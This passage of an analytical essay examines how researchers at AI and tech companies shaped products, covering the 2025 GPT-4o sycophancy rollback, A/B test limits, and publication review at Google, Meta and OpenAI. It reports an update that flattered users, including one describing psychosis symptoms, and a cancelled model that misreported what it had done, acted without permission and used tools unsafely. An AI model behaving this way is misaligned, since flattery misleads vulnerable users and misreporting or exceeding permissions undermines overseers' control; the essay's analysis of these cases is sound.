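Users gave these risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than others. When users appeared to have acted on Claude's moral judgments or sent the messages it had drafted, their ratings fell below normal, and some wrote that they should have trusted their intuition. People who had apparently acted on false beliefs remained satisfied. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them and can serve as a reward signal. It sometimes favored the more disempowering answer, even though Anthropic had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers.

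This is a direct criticism of how developers train assistants. Yet Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) proposed safeguards that could recognise a pattern across a user's conversations, and education for users. The company named no resulting change to training, so on the public evidence the study belongs on the second step.

A likely explanation is that Anthropic already had a way to measure sycophancy and a fairly good idea of what a better answer looked like. The people in the disempowerment study, however, were often getting exactly what they had asked for. To help them, Claude might have to hesitate before writing a message that an adult had requested, and some users would resent that. Distance from the engineers probably isn't the reason, because Anthropic lists the study under its Alignment team, which also works on Claude's character.

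In July, Anthropic released a feature that deals with part of the problem. *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) presents a dashboard that shows people when they use Claude and for what. It also lets them set quiet hours and includes a question about which tasks they would like to keep doing themselves. Anthropic traced the idea to a common theme in its interviews with users, but didn't identify the interviewers. This counts as a product change, but users have to open the dashboard in Settings, and someone who consults Claude before every decision may never do so.

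Anthropic now makes a stronger claim on the Societal Impacts team's web page, where it says it acts on the team's findings through "changes to Claude's behavior, new evaluations, and product improvements". The relationship study supports the claim about Claude's behavior. In the same study, the team said it had begun to report on Claude's honesty and respect for users' autonomy when new models come out, and planned new evaluations for high-stakes questions, including legal and medical ones. The researchers who wanted more influence in 2025 may well have gained some. But one well-documented change to training is not enough to establish the regular practice described on the page.

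### What OpenAI learned from its heaviest users

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a new voice for ChatGPT that sighed, paused for breath and sounded flirtatious. Some outside testers said "I'll miss you" to it when their work ended. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), this led to the company's first study of users' emotional well-being, in which OpenAI safety researchers worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that specialised in how people interact with computers.

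That autumn they analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long trial with 981 people who agreed to use the chatbot daily. The voice made no difference, though they had expected it to. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. These users also had more emotional conversations, and some gave the chatbot pet names.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice, but the participants chose how long to talk. Heavy use might have made people lonelier, or lonely people might have had more reason to keep talking.

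A later experiment, with no authors from AI developers, helps to separate these explanations. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break reduced loneliness, and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI. Those who took the longer break also met more people in person. More than 80 percent of participants had used AI mainly for productivity, and some described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the chatbot.

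If that is right, a chatbot could make people lonelier without ever discussing their feelings. A user who asks ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet has one less reason to speak to a colleague. OpenAI can train a model to give warmer or cooler replies, or to encourage friendships, but this user would not see those changes.

The amount of use may not be the best thing to measure either. In *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026), Anthropic's Societal Impacts team reported that the wellbeing of about 2,000 Claude users tended to be more closely related to how they approached AI than to how much they used it. This finding is correlational, so it doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues, whose design is better suited to finding a cause.

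In August 2025, after the OpenAI and MIT research, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. OpenAI also worked on emotional reliance during this period, including the break reminders. The MIT laboratory examined the new model and found that it did significantly better in conversations that imitated a mental health crisis, but still handled feelings of addiction to chatbots badly.

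It is hard to say how much credit the research deserves. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI came to understand the problem by combining the MIT work with the sycophantic update it had withdrawn in April and reports of disturbing conversations. A family had also sued the company in August over their son's suicide. The research clearly reached the second step and probably contributed to the third. OpenAI did least about the research's finding on the amount of use. A break reminder is a small response to evidence that the heaviest users fare worst, especially from a company that still tracked how often people came back.

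### The Replika warnings

OpenAI's staff worried about emotional dependence long before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the customers for its language model included Replika, an app that let people create AI friends. Many users fell in love with theirs. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote on social media that they needed their AI friends to manage depression or suicidal feelings.

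Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research, also remembered the users' distress. Staff argued about companionship and emotional manipulation in memos and on Slack. Krueger and others thought letting Replika use the model was risky, while their opponents thought adults should be free to do as they liked.

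OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its technology for adult content. If the warnings led to this, they did more than change a product and came close to the fifth step, because OpenAI gave up a whole line of use. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries establish only the order of events, and OpenAI might also have had commercial or legal reasons. Krueger told the reporters that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", but the account of the debate depends on what Krueger and others remembered five years later.

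In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had managed to mitigate the serious mental health problems. OpenAI planned to end the ban on erotic conversations for adult users, and at the end of November it described the change as coming soon. It intended to ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being, but the council received the question after the company had announced the plan. The people who argued in 2020 for the freedom of adults had been overruled for about four years, but a company can reverse a usage rule simply by making another decision.

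### Skin tones and cropped faces

The clearest success by a trained sociologist concerns image software. Ellis Monk of Harvard studies how people's treatment varies with their skin shade, including within the same race. Engineers commonly used the Fitzpatrick scale to check whether image software worked for everyone. A dermatologist had developed the scale in the 1970s to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, and most of its six types describe lighter skin. A face detector could fail often on the darkest skin and still get a respectable average score for the broad category that included that skin.

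Monk's scale has ten shades, including more for darker skin. Google adopted it in May 2022 and published it for anyone to use. The company used it to test its own image systems and to let people narrow some searches, such as those for makeup, by skin tone. The link is hard to dispute, since Google announced the partnership and the scale carries his name. The scale reached the third step. However, Monk remained a Harvard professor, so he was more a guest than an employee.

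Monk's scale replaced an instrument that engineers already used, so they could adopt it without changing much else about their work. Google researchers working with him later found that people could apply the scale reliably, but that raters in different parts of the world drew the boundaries between shades differently. The researchers recommended using raters from a range of places and collecting several ratings for each image.

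Twitter went further and gave up most of an algorithm it had used since 2018 to crop photographs for display. The algorithm predicted where people would look first and kept that part of the picture. In 2020 users noticed that it seemed to keep white faces more often than Black ones. Three of Twitter's machine learning researchers, Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra, then tested it by placing portraits of two people in the same image and recording which one it kept.

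The results, which Twitter published in May 2021, compared the program's choices with equal treatment:

| Comparison | Difference from equal treatment |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 8% in favor of women |
| White and Black people | 4% in favor of white people |
| White and Black women | 7% in favor of white women |
| White and Black men | 2% in favor of white men |

The gaps were smaller than some examples users had shared might suggest. But the program cropped around the single highest-scoring point, so a trivial difference between two faces' scores could determine which person was cropped out. The researchers also argued that statistics couldn't settle the matter, because even a perfectly balanced program would have taken away people's choice about how to present themselves.

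In May 2021, Twitter began showing ordinary single photographs in full on its mobile apps. Later that month, Rumman Chowdhury, who has a doctorate in political science and led the Twitter team that studied the company's image cropping, concluded that people were the best judges of how to crop their own pictures. The company dismissed most of her team after its sale in 2022.

Twitter chose to do without the technology instead of building a fairer version, which looks like the fifth step. But the company had already promised in October 2020, before Chowdhury arrived, to rely less on automatic cropping. The study probably gave Twitter better reasons for a decision that public complaints had prompted.

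### What made these findings usable

The findings that spread furthest usually came with something engineers could use. Clio was a working tool, and Monk's scale was ready to apply. Huang's public principle could go straight into a constitution, and the relationship study supplied situations for training. Xerox's anthropologists had a similar advantage because the company's computer scientists built prototypes. Many of the people who produced these findings at AI developers could program or worked every day with people who could. An ethnographer hired alone would struggle to match that.

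Most of the changes also cost the company little and addressed problems it already accepted as faults, such as spam accounts or a camera that failed on dark skin. The decision about Replika was different, because some employees didn't regard erotic companions as a problem, and OpenAI later came to agree with them. The findings on heavy use and on users' fondness for disempowering answers are harder still for a company to act on, because they cast doubt on the signs it uses to tell that people like its product. Companies also choose which successes to publish, so this record may make influence look more common than it is, though it could equally omit changes that were made quietly.

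None of these findings reached the fourth step, stopping or delaying the launch of a model. Anthropic used Clio to look for unexpected harms from Claude's ability to operate a computer, but only after releasing it. OpenAI began its study of emotional use months after demonstrating the voice that had prompted it. Almost nothing reached the fifth step either. Twitter and OpenAI each gave something up, but only partly because of research, and Anthropic built a dashboard that users can ignore. In April 2025 OpenAI's model behavior staff objected to an update before its launch, and the company released it anyway.

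## Why did usage figures override a warning at OpenAI in April 2025?

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had updated it several times in the previous year, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. The update of 25 April flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. Some OpenAI staff had found fault with the update before its launch.

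OpenAI published one detailed account of the episode on 2 May. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote the other that November for the New York Times, which had interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The accounts agree on most of the story but differ on how clear the warning was.

### How the update learned to flatter

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One was a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to press thumbs-up when a chatbot agrees with them.

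OpenAI thinks that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An invented example shows how this can make a model more flattering without anyone deciding that it should be. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.66. If its share falls to 60 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64, and training makes flattery more likely.

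Staff offered other explanations too. Joanne Jang, who then led Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback (Georgetown Law, *Tech Brief*, 2025). Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, blamed the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

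OpenAI had already been training GPT-4o on users' preferences. In a passage reproduced by the blogger ziyunli, the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions trained heavily in this way hardly improved on tests of science or reasoning, but users liked the model. Engineers therefore kept relying on users' choices in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

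For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes. They picked a handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested these on some users. The clear winner was a version staff came to call HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told the reporters that it was controversial when OpenAI began tracking usage in early 2023. Some researchers asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of an update's success.

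### What the testers noticed

HH still had to pass the Model Behavior team's "vibe check". A member of the team told the New York Times that HH felt off because it did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI's account is milder. The company acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but says nobody "explicitly flagged" it during hands-on testing, partly because some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Others had indicated that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

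Both accounts could be true, since people can discuss a problem on Slack for days without anyone formally objecting to the release. The people who approved the launch may then have received a much vaguer warning than the one the team was discussing. Each side also had an interest in its version. A vague warning made OpenAI's decision look more reasonable, while the employees spoke after events had proved the team right. The channel probably existed, since three people reported it, but neither account shows what people wrote there or who read it.

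It also isn't clear who approved the update. In its account, OpenAI says only that "we" made the decision. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's brief, by four former US government technology officials, listed the question of who approved it as open, along with what internal messages would show about the company's knowledge of the risk.

The testers were model designers, not necessarily social scientists. OpenAI relies on their judgment, taste, and knowledge of its rules for model behavior. They were studying a model by talking to it, rather than studying the people who use it.

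The case still bears on embedded social scientists, because their findings often reach a launch decision in the same form, as a close observer's report of a pattern that no existing test measures. Colleagues then have to weigh that report against a chart. An ethnographer might have been in a stronger position if she had been given a week to watch twenty people use HH. She could then have described its effect on them, which is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste.

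### The launch and the rollback

OpenAI later said it had considered whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" when the evaluations and the A/B test were positive. It decided to launch because the users who had tried the model liked it. The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved ChatGPT's intelligence and personality.

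Users complained right away. When one mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Other answers were more alarming. When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT praised them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

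The restored version, GG, dated from late March. OpenAI called its behavior "more balanced", which was true compared with HH. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding, so hundreds of millions of people went back to using it.

This limits how much good Model Behavior could have done by stopping the launch. HH was public for only about four days, so it probably doesn't account for most of the nearly 50 mental health crises during ChatGPT conversations that the New York Times uncovered. Altman was already receiving strange emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Blocking HH would have spared users the worst of the flattery but left them with GG. Protecting them better would have required retraining GG.

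### What an A/B test can detect

A/B tests measure common outcomes well but rare ones poorly. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. The estimate doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed, since some would have been ill anyway.

Suppose a company gives the old model to 10,000 people and the new one to another 10,000. OpenAI said only that its test involved a small number of users, so these group sizes are illustrative. At a rate of 0.07 percent, about 7 people in the first group would show such signs. If the new model raised the rate by half, to 0.105 percent, 10 or 11 people in the second group would show them. A difference of three or four people could easily be due to chance.

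A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.0007 and 0.00105, each group needs about 112,000 people. With 10,000 in each, the chance of detecting the increase would be only about 13 percent.

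Even this assumes that the company can tell exactly who shows the signs. In practice it would need an automatic detector, and when the signs are rare, false alarms can make up much of what a detector flags. The last row of the table uses the hypothetical detector described earlier for emotional attachment, which catches 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It also assumes that false alarms are equally common with both models.

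| Outcome | Old model | New model | People needed in each group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Users who come back every day (invented rates) | 50% | 52% | 9,800 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania, measured perfectly | 0.07% | 0.105% | 112,000 |
| The same signs, measured with an imperfect detector | 1.06% flagged | 1.09% flagged | 1.7 million |

A test with 10,000 people in each group could therefore detect a modest rise in daily use but would probably miss a large rise in severe illness. The company might then see the benefit to itself but not the harm to users. If the same rates had applied to ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users in April 2025, a 50% increase in severe illness would have affected another 175,000 people in a week. There is no evidence that HH had an effect this large, but the A/B test couldn't have ruled it out.

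OpenAI had enough users to run a much bigger test, but that would have exposed more people to a model its testers distrusted. The test would also have needed a way to measure psychological distress. At the time, the company's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. Without such a measure, a bigger test would only have given OpenAI a more precise figure for how much people liked HH.

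The flattery itself was so common that users spotted it almost immediately, so sample size is no excuse for missing it. Two people comparing a few hundred answers from HH and GG would probably have seen the difference. OpenAI's rules for the model already prohibited sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, but OpenAI's release process had no such test. The process also left out OpenAI's research on emotional reliance, including its study with MIT.

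The A/B test may have made the problem look like a success. OpenAI had just trained the model on users' approval, and a flattering model is likely to get more approval and more return visits. A good test result therefore partly confirmed that the training had worked.

### The case for launching anyway

OpenAI's decision was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. If testers say only that a model feels slightly off, engineers don't know what to fix or how to tell when they have fixed it. OpenAI's testers don't seem to have agreed on what was wrong, since some were mainly concerned about tone and style. People who design a chatbot's voice may also object to a new version because it is unfamiliar. Experienced testers can probably find something to dislike in any model, so a company that held back a model over every misgiving would release very few.

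The people in the A/B test were using ChatGPT for their own purposes, and they preferred HH. A designer who overrules them claims to know better than they do what is good for them, and designers can be wrong.

Users and experts still disagree. Psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but some users complained that it was cold and felt they had lost a friend. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used it every day. One of them wrote that every model could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". Usage figures can reflect people's attachment to a model, but they don't measure whether that attachment is good for them.

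Still, OpenAI could have delayed HH instead of launching or abandoning it. The warning's vagueness was a much better reason to investigate than to go ahead. OpenAI could have given the testers another week to write down what bothered them and collect examples. If the New York Times account is right, they had already complained that HH was "too eager to keep the conversation going" and that it "validates the user too much," and a team can turn both complaints into evaluations. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it doesn't seem to have been urgent, and a short delay would have done little harm.

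Before the launch, OpenAI heard and discussed the testers' judgment, which is only the first step on the scale of influence. The company sped up its work on sycophancy tests and restored GG only after the public made the same complaint.

### The promise and the pressure to grow

In its 2 May account, OpenAI promised that its safety reviews would formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when an A/B test looked good. Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's unease could have stopped HH.

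OpenAI didn't say who could invoke the promised rule or how strong a qualitative signal had to be to trigger it, and it gave testers no veto. Outsiders also had little way to check whether OpenAI followed the rule. Georgetown Law pointed out in July that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

Usage had become an even more pressing concern by October 2025, when Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

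Altman raised OpenAI's alert level to "code red" in December. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he told staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents so they could improve ChatGPT. He also wanted "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal's reporting. OpenAI had blamed its use of such signals for the sycophantic update seven months earlier.

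None of this broke the promise, because a company can try to attract more users and still refuse to release a bad model, and it can use feedback well or badly. But the Code Orange goal was very close to the measure on which HH had done so well. A tester who objected to a similar model in November would have been arguing against a target Turley had set for the whole company.

### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

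OpenAI has made behavior a bigger part of its release process. It said in May 2025 that it was adding evaluations for sycophancy, and tests for emotional reliance followed in October. It has also delayed a product partly because of internal objections. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) reported in March that the company had indefinitely postponed its plan for erotic conversations. Staff had objected, and advisers warned that the feature could become a "suicide coach". But the age checks also made too many errors and investors had doubts, so it is hard to tell how much the warnings mattered.

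The best evidence that OpenAI will block a model because of its behavior came in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told him that the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

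The decision had a downside, because the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. The May 2025 list included both deception and reliability. OpenAI has therefore kept that part of its promise at least once, and a finding about a model's behavior has reached the fourth step on the scale.

The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra had an advantage over the testers of HH because the model had also done poorly on alignment tests. OpenAI had reported a new set of these tests when it released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, including tests of whether a model stays within its permissions. The objection therefore came with scores and a comparison with the previous model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had slowed work on Astra a month before the GPT-6 Astra release for a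 different reason, its cyber capabilities.

The harder part of the promise covered cases like HH, where users like a model, its scores look good, and the only evidence against it is the judgment of people who have spent time with it. As of late 2026, there is no public example of OpenAI stopping a launch on that evidence alone. It may have done so privately, since it makes many versions of each model and seldom explains why it dropped the ones it didn't release.

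## Can they publish findings that embarrass their employer?

A researcher who loses an argument inside a company can sometimes win it by publishing the finding, if journalists, customers or regulators take it up. The testers who disliked OpenAI's April 2025 update had only their impressions to offer, and the public first learned of those impressions from OpenAI, after it had withdrawn the update. A social scientist with data could make a stronger case to the public, if her employer lets her publish the data.

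How AI developers use their right to review research before publication matters a good deal, because they hold the conversations and outsiders can't repeat most of the studies.

### How a review works

Publication review often begins before the study, when a manager or lawyer decides whether a researcher may pursue her proposed question and which data she may use. When she has a draft, colleagues check its quality, security staff look for anything that would help an attacker, and lawyers look for trade secrets and personal data. Policy or communications staff may also read it if the subject is sensitive.

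Many of these checks are reasonable. A paper on what people confide to a chatbot shouldn't let anyone work out who they are. But a reviewer who dislikes a finding can raise the same objections as one who is worried about privacy, and the researcher may not be able to tell which motive is behind them.

A refusal to publish is the easiest restriction to notice, because the paper is already finished and its author is likely to object. Delay is less obvious. If a company takes a year to approve a study of one model's effects, it may have retired the model by then and can truthfully call the findings out of date. If the company softens the wording, the paper still looks complete to anyone who never saw the draft. Not approving a question for study is the hardest restriction to prove, because it leaves almost no trace.

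Even if nobody falsifies anything, mild selection can mislead people who read every published paper. Suppose a company's researchers complete 20 sound studies, of which 10 find harm and 10 don't. If reviewers approve 5 of the studies that find harm and 9 of those that don't, only 5 of the 14 published papers, or 36 percent, report harm, compared with half of the completed studies.

### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

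In 2020 Google added a "sensitive topics" review to its ordinary checks on research papers. Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters in December of that year that researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking on subjects such as face analysis, content recommendation software, and sorting people by race, gender or politics.

One paper on recommendation software shows how the review could change wording. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. In the published version, the authors wrote instead that the systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. They also removed references to Google's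 products.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had a more public dispute. She had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the risks of large language models, with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others. They argued that training the models used a lot of energy, that internet text overrepresented some people's views, and that readers would mistake fluent output for understanding. The paper drew mostly on published research and was hardly an exposé, but Google already used a language model in its search engine.

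Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google wouldn't meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says it fired her.

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, replied for the company that the authors had submitted the paper for review only a day before its deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks. He said the paper also ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that Google was trying to improve the review process.

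His complaint about the missing research is an ordinary scientific one and may have been fair. But conference referees check for such omissions, and a few added paragraphs would have fixed them. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote publicly that Google's reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

The paper came out in March 2021 anyway and became one of the best known on language models. Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, was credited under a barely disguised name. Google had fired her in February, accusing her of taking confidential documents out of the company. The review did not stop publication, but it led to the team losing both of its leaders, and a less famous researcher might well have withdrawn the paper.

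Neither Gebru nor Mitchell trained as a social scientist, but their case applies to social scientists too, because Google's extra review depended on a project's subject rather than its methods. An anthropologist who wanted to study recommendation software would have faced review by the same lawyers.

### What Meta's researchers were allowed to ask

Frances Haugen revealed how much a company can learn about its users without publishing it. She was a product manager at Facebook and left in 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents, including many studies by the company's own researchers. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal and the US government. The best-known finding was that 32 percent of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they were already unhappy with their bodies.

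Facebook, now Meta, replied that the press had misread the research. It said that the figure applied to girls who already felt bad, and that some of the studies were very small. On 11 of the 12 problems in one survey, girls who struggled with the problem said more often that Instagram helped than that it hurt. These are fair points about self-reported data, but they would have been easier to accept if the company had published the studies and their methods before somebody leaked them.

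By contrast, a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury in August 2026 that the company shouldn't release its user research, because the leak had taught him that people would misinterpret it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*.

The day after the Journal's story, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, emailed senior colleagues that he was considering whether to change how the company researched social issues. New Mexico's attorney general later obtained the email for a lawsuit. The Verge's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues* describes the discussion that followed the email. Zuckerberg said that Apple didn't seem to study such problems, which had "worked surprisingly well for them". He also thought Meta deserved praise for doing the work.

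Two executives wanted to continue the research. One of them, Javier Olivan, suggested limiting it to problems that were clearly correlated with use of the company's products, although it often takes a study to establish whether a problem is. Guy Rosen, who led the company's work on integrity, then listed options that ranged from centralising the teams that studied sensitive topics, to control who saw their work, to the more drastic step of disbanding them and hiring outsiders when necessary.

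The executives chose to centralise. They planned to announce the decision after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified to Congress, until he warned them that waiting would make it look as though he had been hiding something. Meta told The Verge that it was proud of its "transparent, industry-leading research" and still used it to improve its products, for example by building protections into teenagers' accounts.

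In September 2025, two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee what it was like to work under the new controls. Cayce Savage, who has a graduate degree in experimental psychology, worked at Meta from 2019 to 2023. Jason Sattizahn, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, worked there from 2018 to 2024. Both had studied safety in virtual reality (VR), where people wearing headsets meet as animated figures.

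In *Statement of Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025) described a "legal counterpart" who told her what she could study and made sure her reports wouldn't create risk for Meta if they became public. The scrutiny grew so much that she doubted she could have issued her early 2022 reports a year later. She could not tell senators what percentage of children were harmed in VR because Meta had not allowed her to find out.

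*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) describes almost every kind of restriction. Sattizahn said that in sensitive areas, Meta's lawyers had to approve plans, data and reports at every stage. He said the company stopped some studies partway through, softened or erased findings, and had recordings and notes destroyed. He also said it wanted outside contractors to hold users' reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

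One of his own surveys illustrates several of these. It found that 44 percent of VR users reported harm in the previous three weeks. That measure is very broad because it includes rudeness, which 39 percent had experienced, but 14 percent reported physical sexual advances. The harm caused anxiety or stress for 47 percent of women and 23 percent of men. Sattizahn says Meta told him to present the findings as an industry-wide problem, then removed the questions about psychological and emotional harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to have.

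A Meta spokesperson called the claims "nonsense" and said they were based on selectively leaked documents. According to Fox News, the company said it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people and had approved nearly 180 Reality Labs studies since the start of 2022 on issues including youth safety and well-being.

Both sides could be right about the facts. Savage led research on young people herself, so she almost certainly didn't mean that Meta banned all of it, and a count of approved studies doesn't show which questions the lawyers removed. Meta could settle much of the argument by publishing the researchers' original proposals beside the final questionnaires. Five other current and former Meta researchers took part in the disclosure, which makes it harder to dismiss as a personal grievance.

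The review that Savage and Sattizahn described extended beyond publications to the reports they wrote for colleagues, which lawyers read as though a journalist might one day have them. If a lawyer removes a finding from an internal report, someone with authority over the product may never hear it, and that is only the first step on the scale of influence.

### The economists who left OpenAI

At OpenAI, the complaint has been more about emphasis than outright suppression. WIRED reported in December 2025 that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing its economic research team's negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. According to Gizmodo's summary, at least two employees had reportedly quit over this. One was Tom Cunningham, who then joined the nonprofit METR. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and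 acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that the company shouldn't avoid hard subjects but, because it puts AI into the world, must also "build the solutions". OpenAI told WIRED that its economists studied disruption as well as benefits.

Kwon has a point, because OpenAI would be partly responsible for the job losses, whereas a professor who predicts unemployment can leave the remedy to other people. But that doesn't mean a finding should wait for a remedy. Nobody knows how to replace the income of an entire profession, such as translators, so a company that published problems only alongside solutions would hold back the worst news longest. Kwon may not have meant that, but a cautious reviewer could easily apply his argument that way.

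OpenAI had published uncomfortable economic findings before. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Pamela Mishkin and others estimated that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about 19 percent of American workers. Cunningham co-wrote a large study of how people use ChatGPT, published in September 2025. The evidence that OpenAI became less willing to publish such findings comes from former employees and anonymous sources, and nobody has produced a paper that OpenAI refused to publish. But Cunningham was well placed to know, and he made the charge to his colleagues rather than to the press.

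Miles Brundage had left a year earlier, partly for a similar reason. He has a doctorate in the social dimensions of science and technology from Arizona State University, and he advised OpenAI on preparing for very capable AI. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* lists "more freedom to publish" among his reasons. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules and thought some limits reasonable, but the limits had become too much for him. He still considered the company an exciting place for many kinds of work.

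OpenAI now also has Economists in Residence, academics who join the team part-time and "lead their own work". A university salary should make it easier for them to argue with a reviewer, but their freedom will depend on who has the final say over their papers.

### Leaving in order to speak

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked with Cunningham on the ChatGPT study, objected publicly. She resigned on the Monday in February 2026 when OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT (Edwards, 2026, *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*). Her essay explaining why appeared in the New York Times that Wednesday.

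Hitzig had spent two years helping to shape how OpenAI built and priced its models. In the essay, which DT Next reprinted, she wrote that she didn't consider advertising immoral. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules, which require ads to be clearly labeled, appear below the answer and have no influence on it, but she worried about later ones. She wrote that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden purpose. Once the company depended on advertising, she argued, it would have a strong reason to override its own rules. She pointed out that Facebook had once promised its users a vote on policy changes and then stopped holding the votes.

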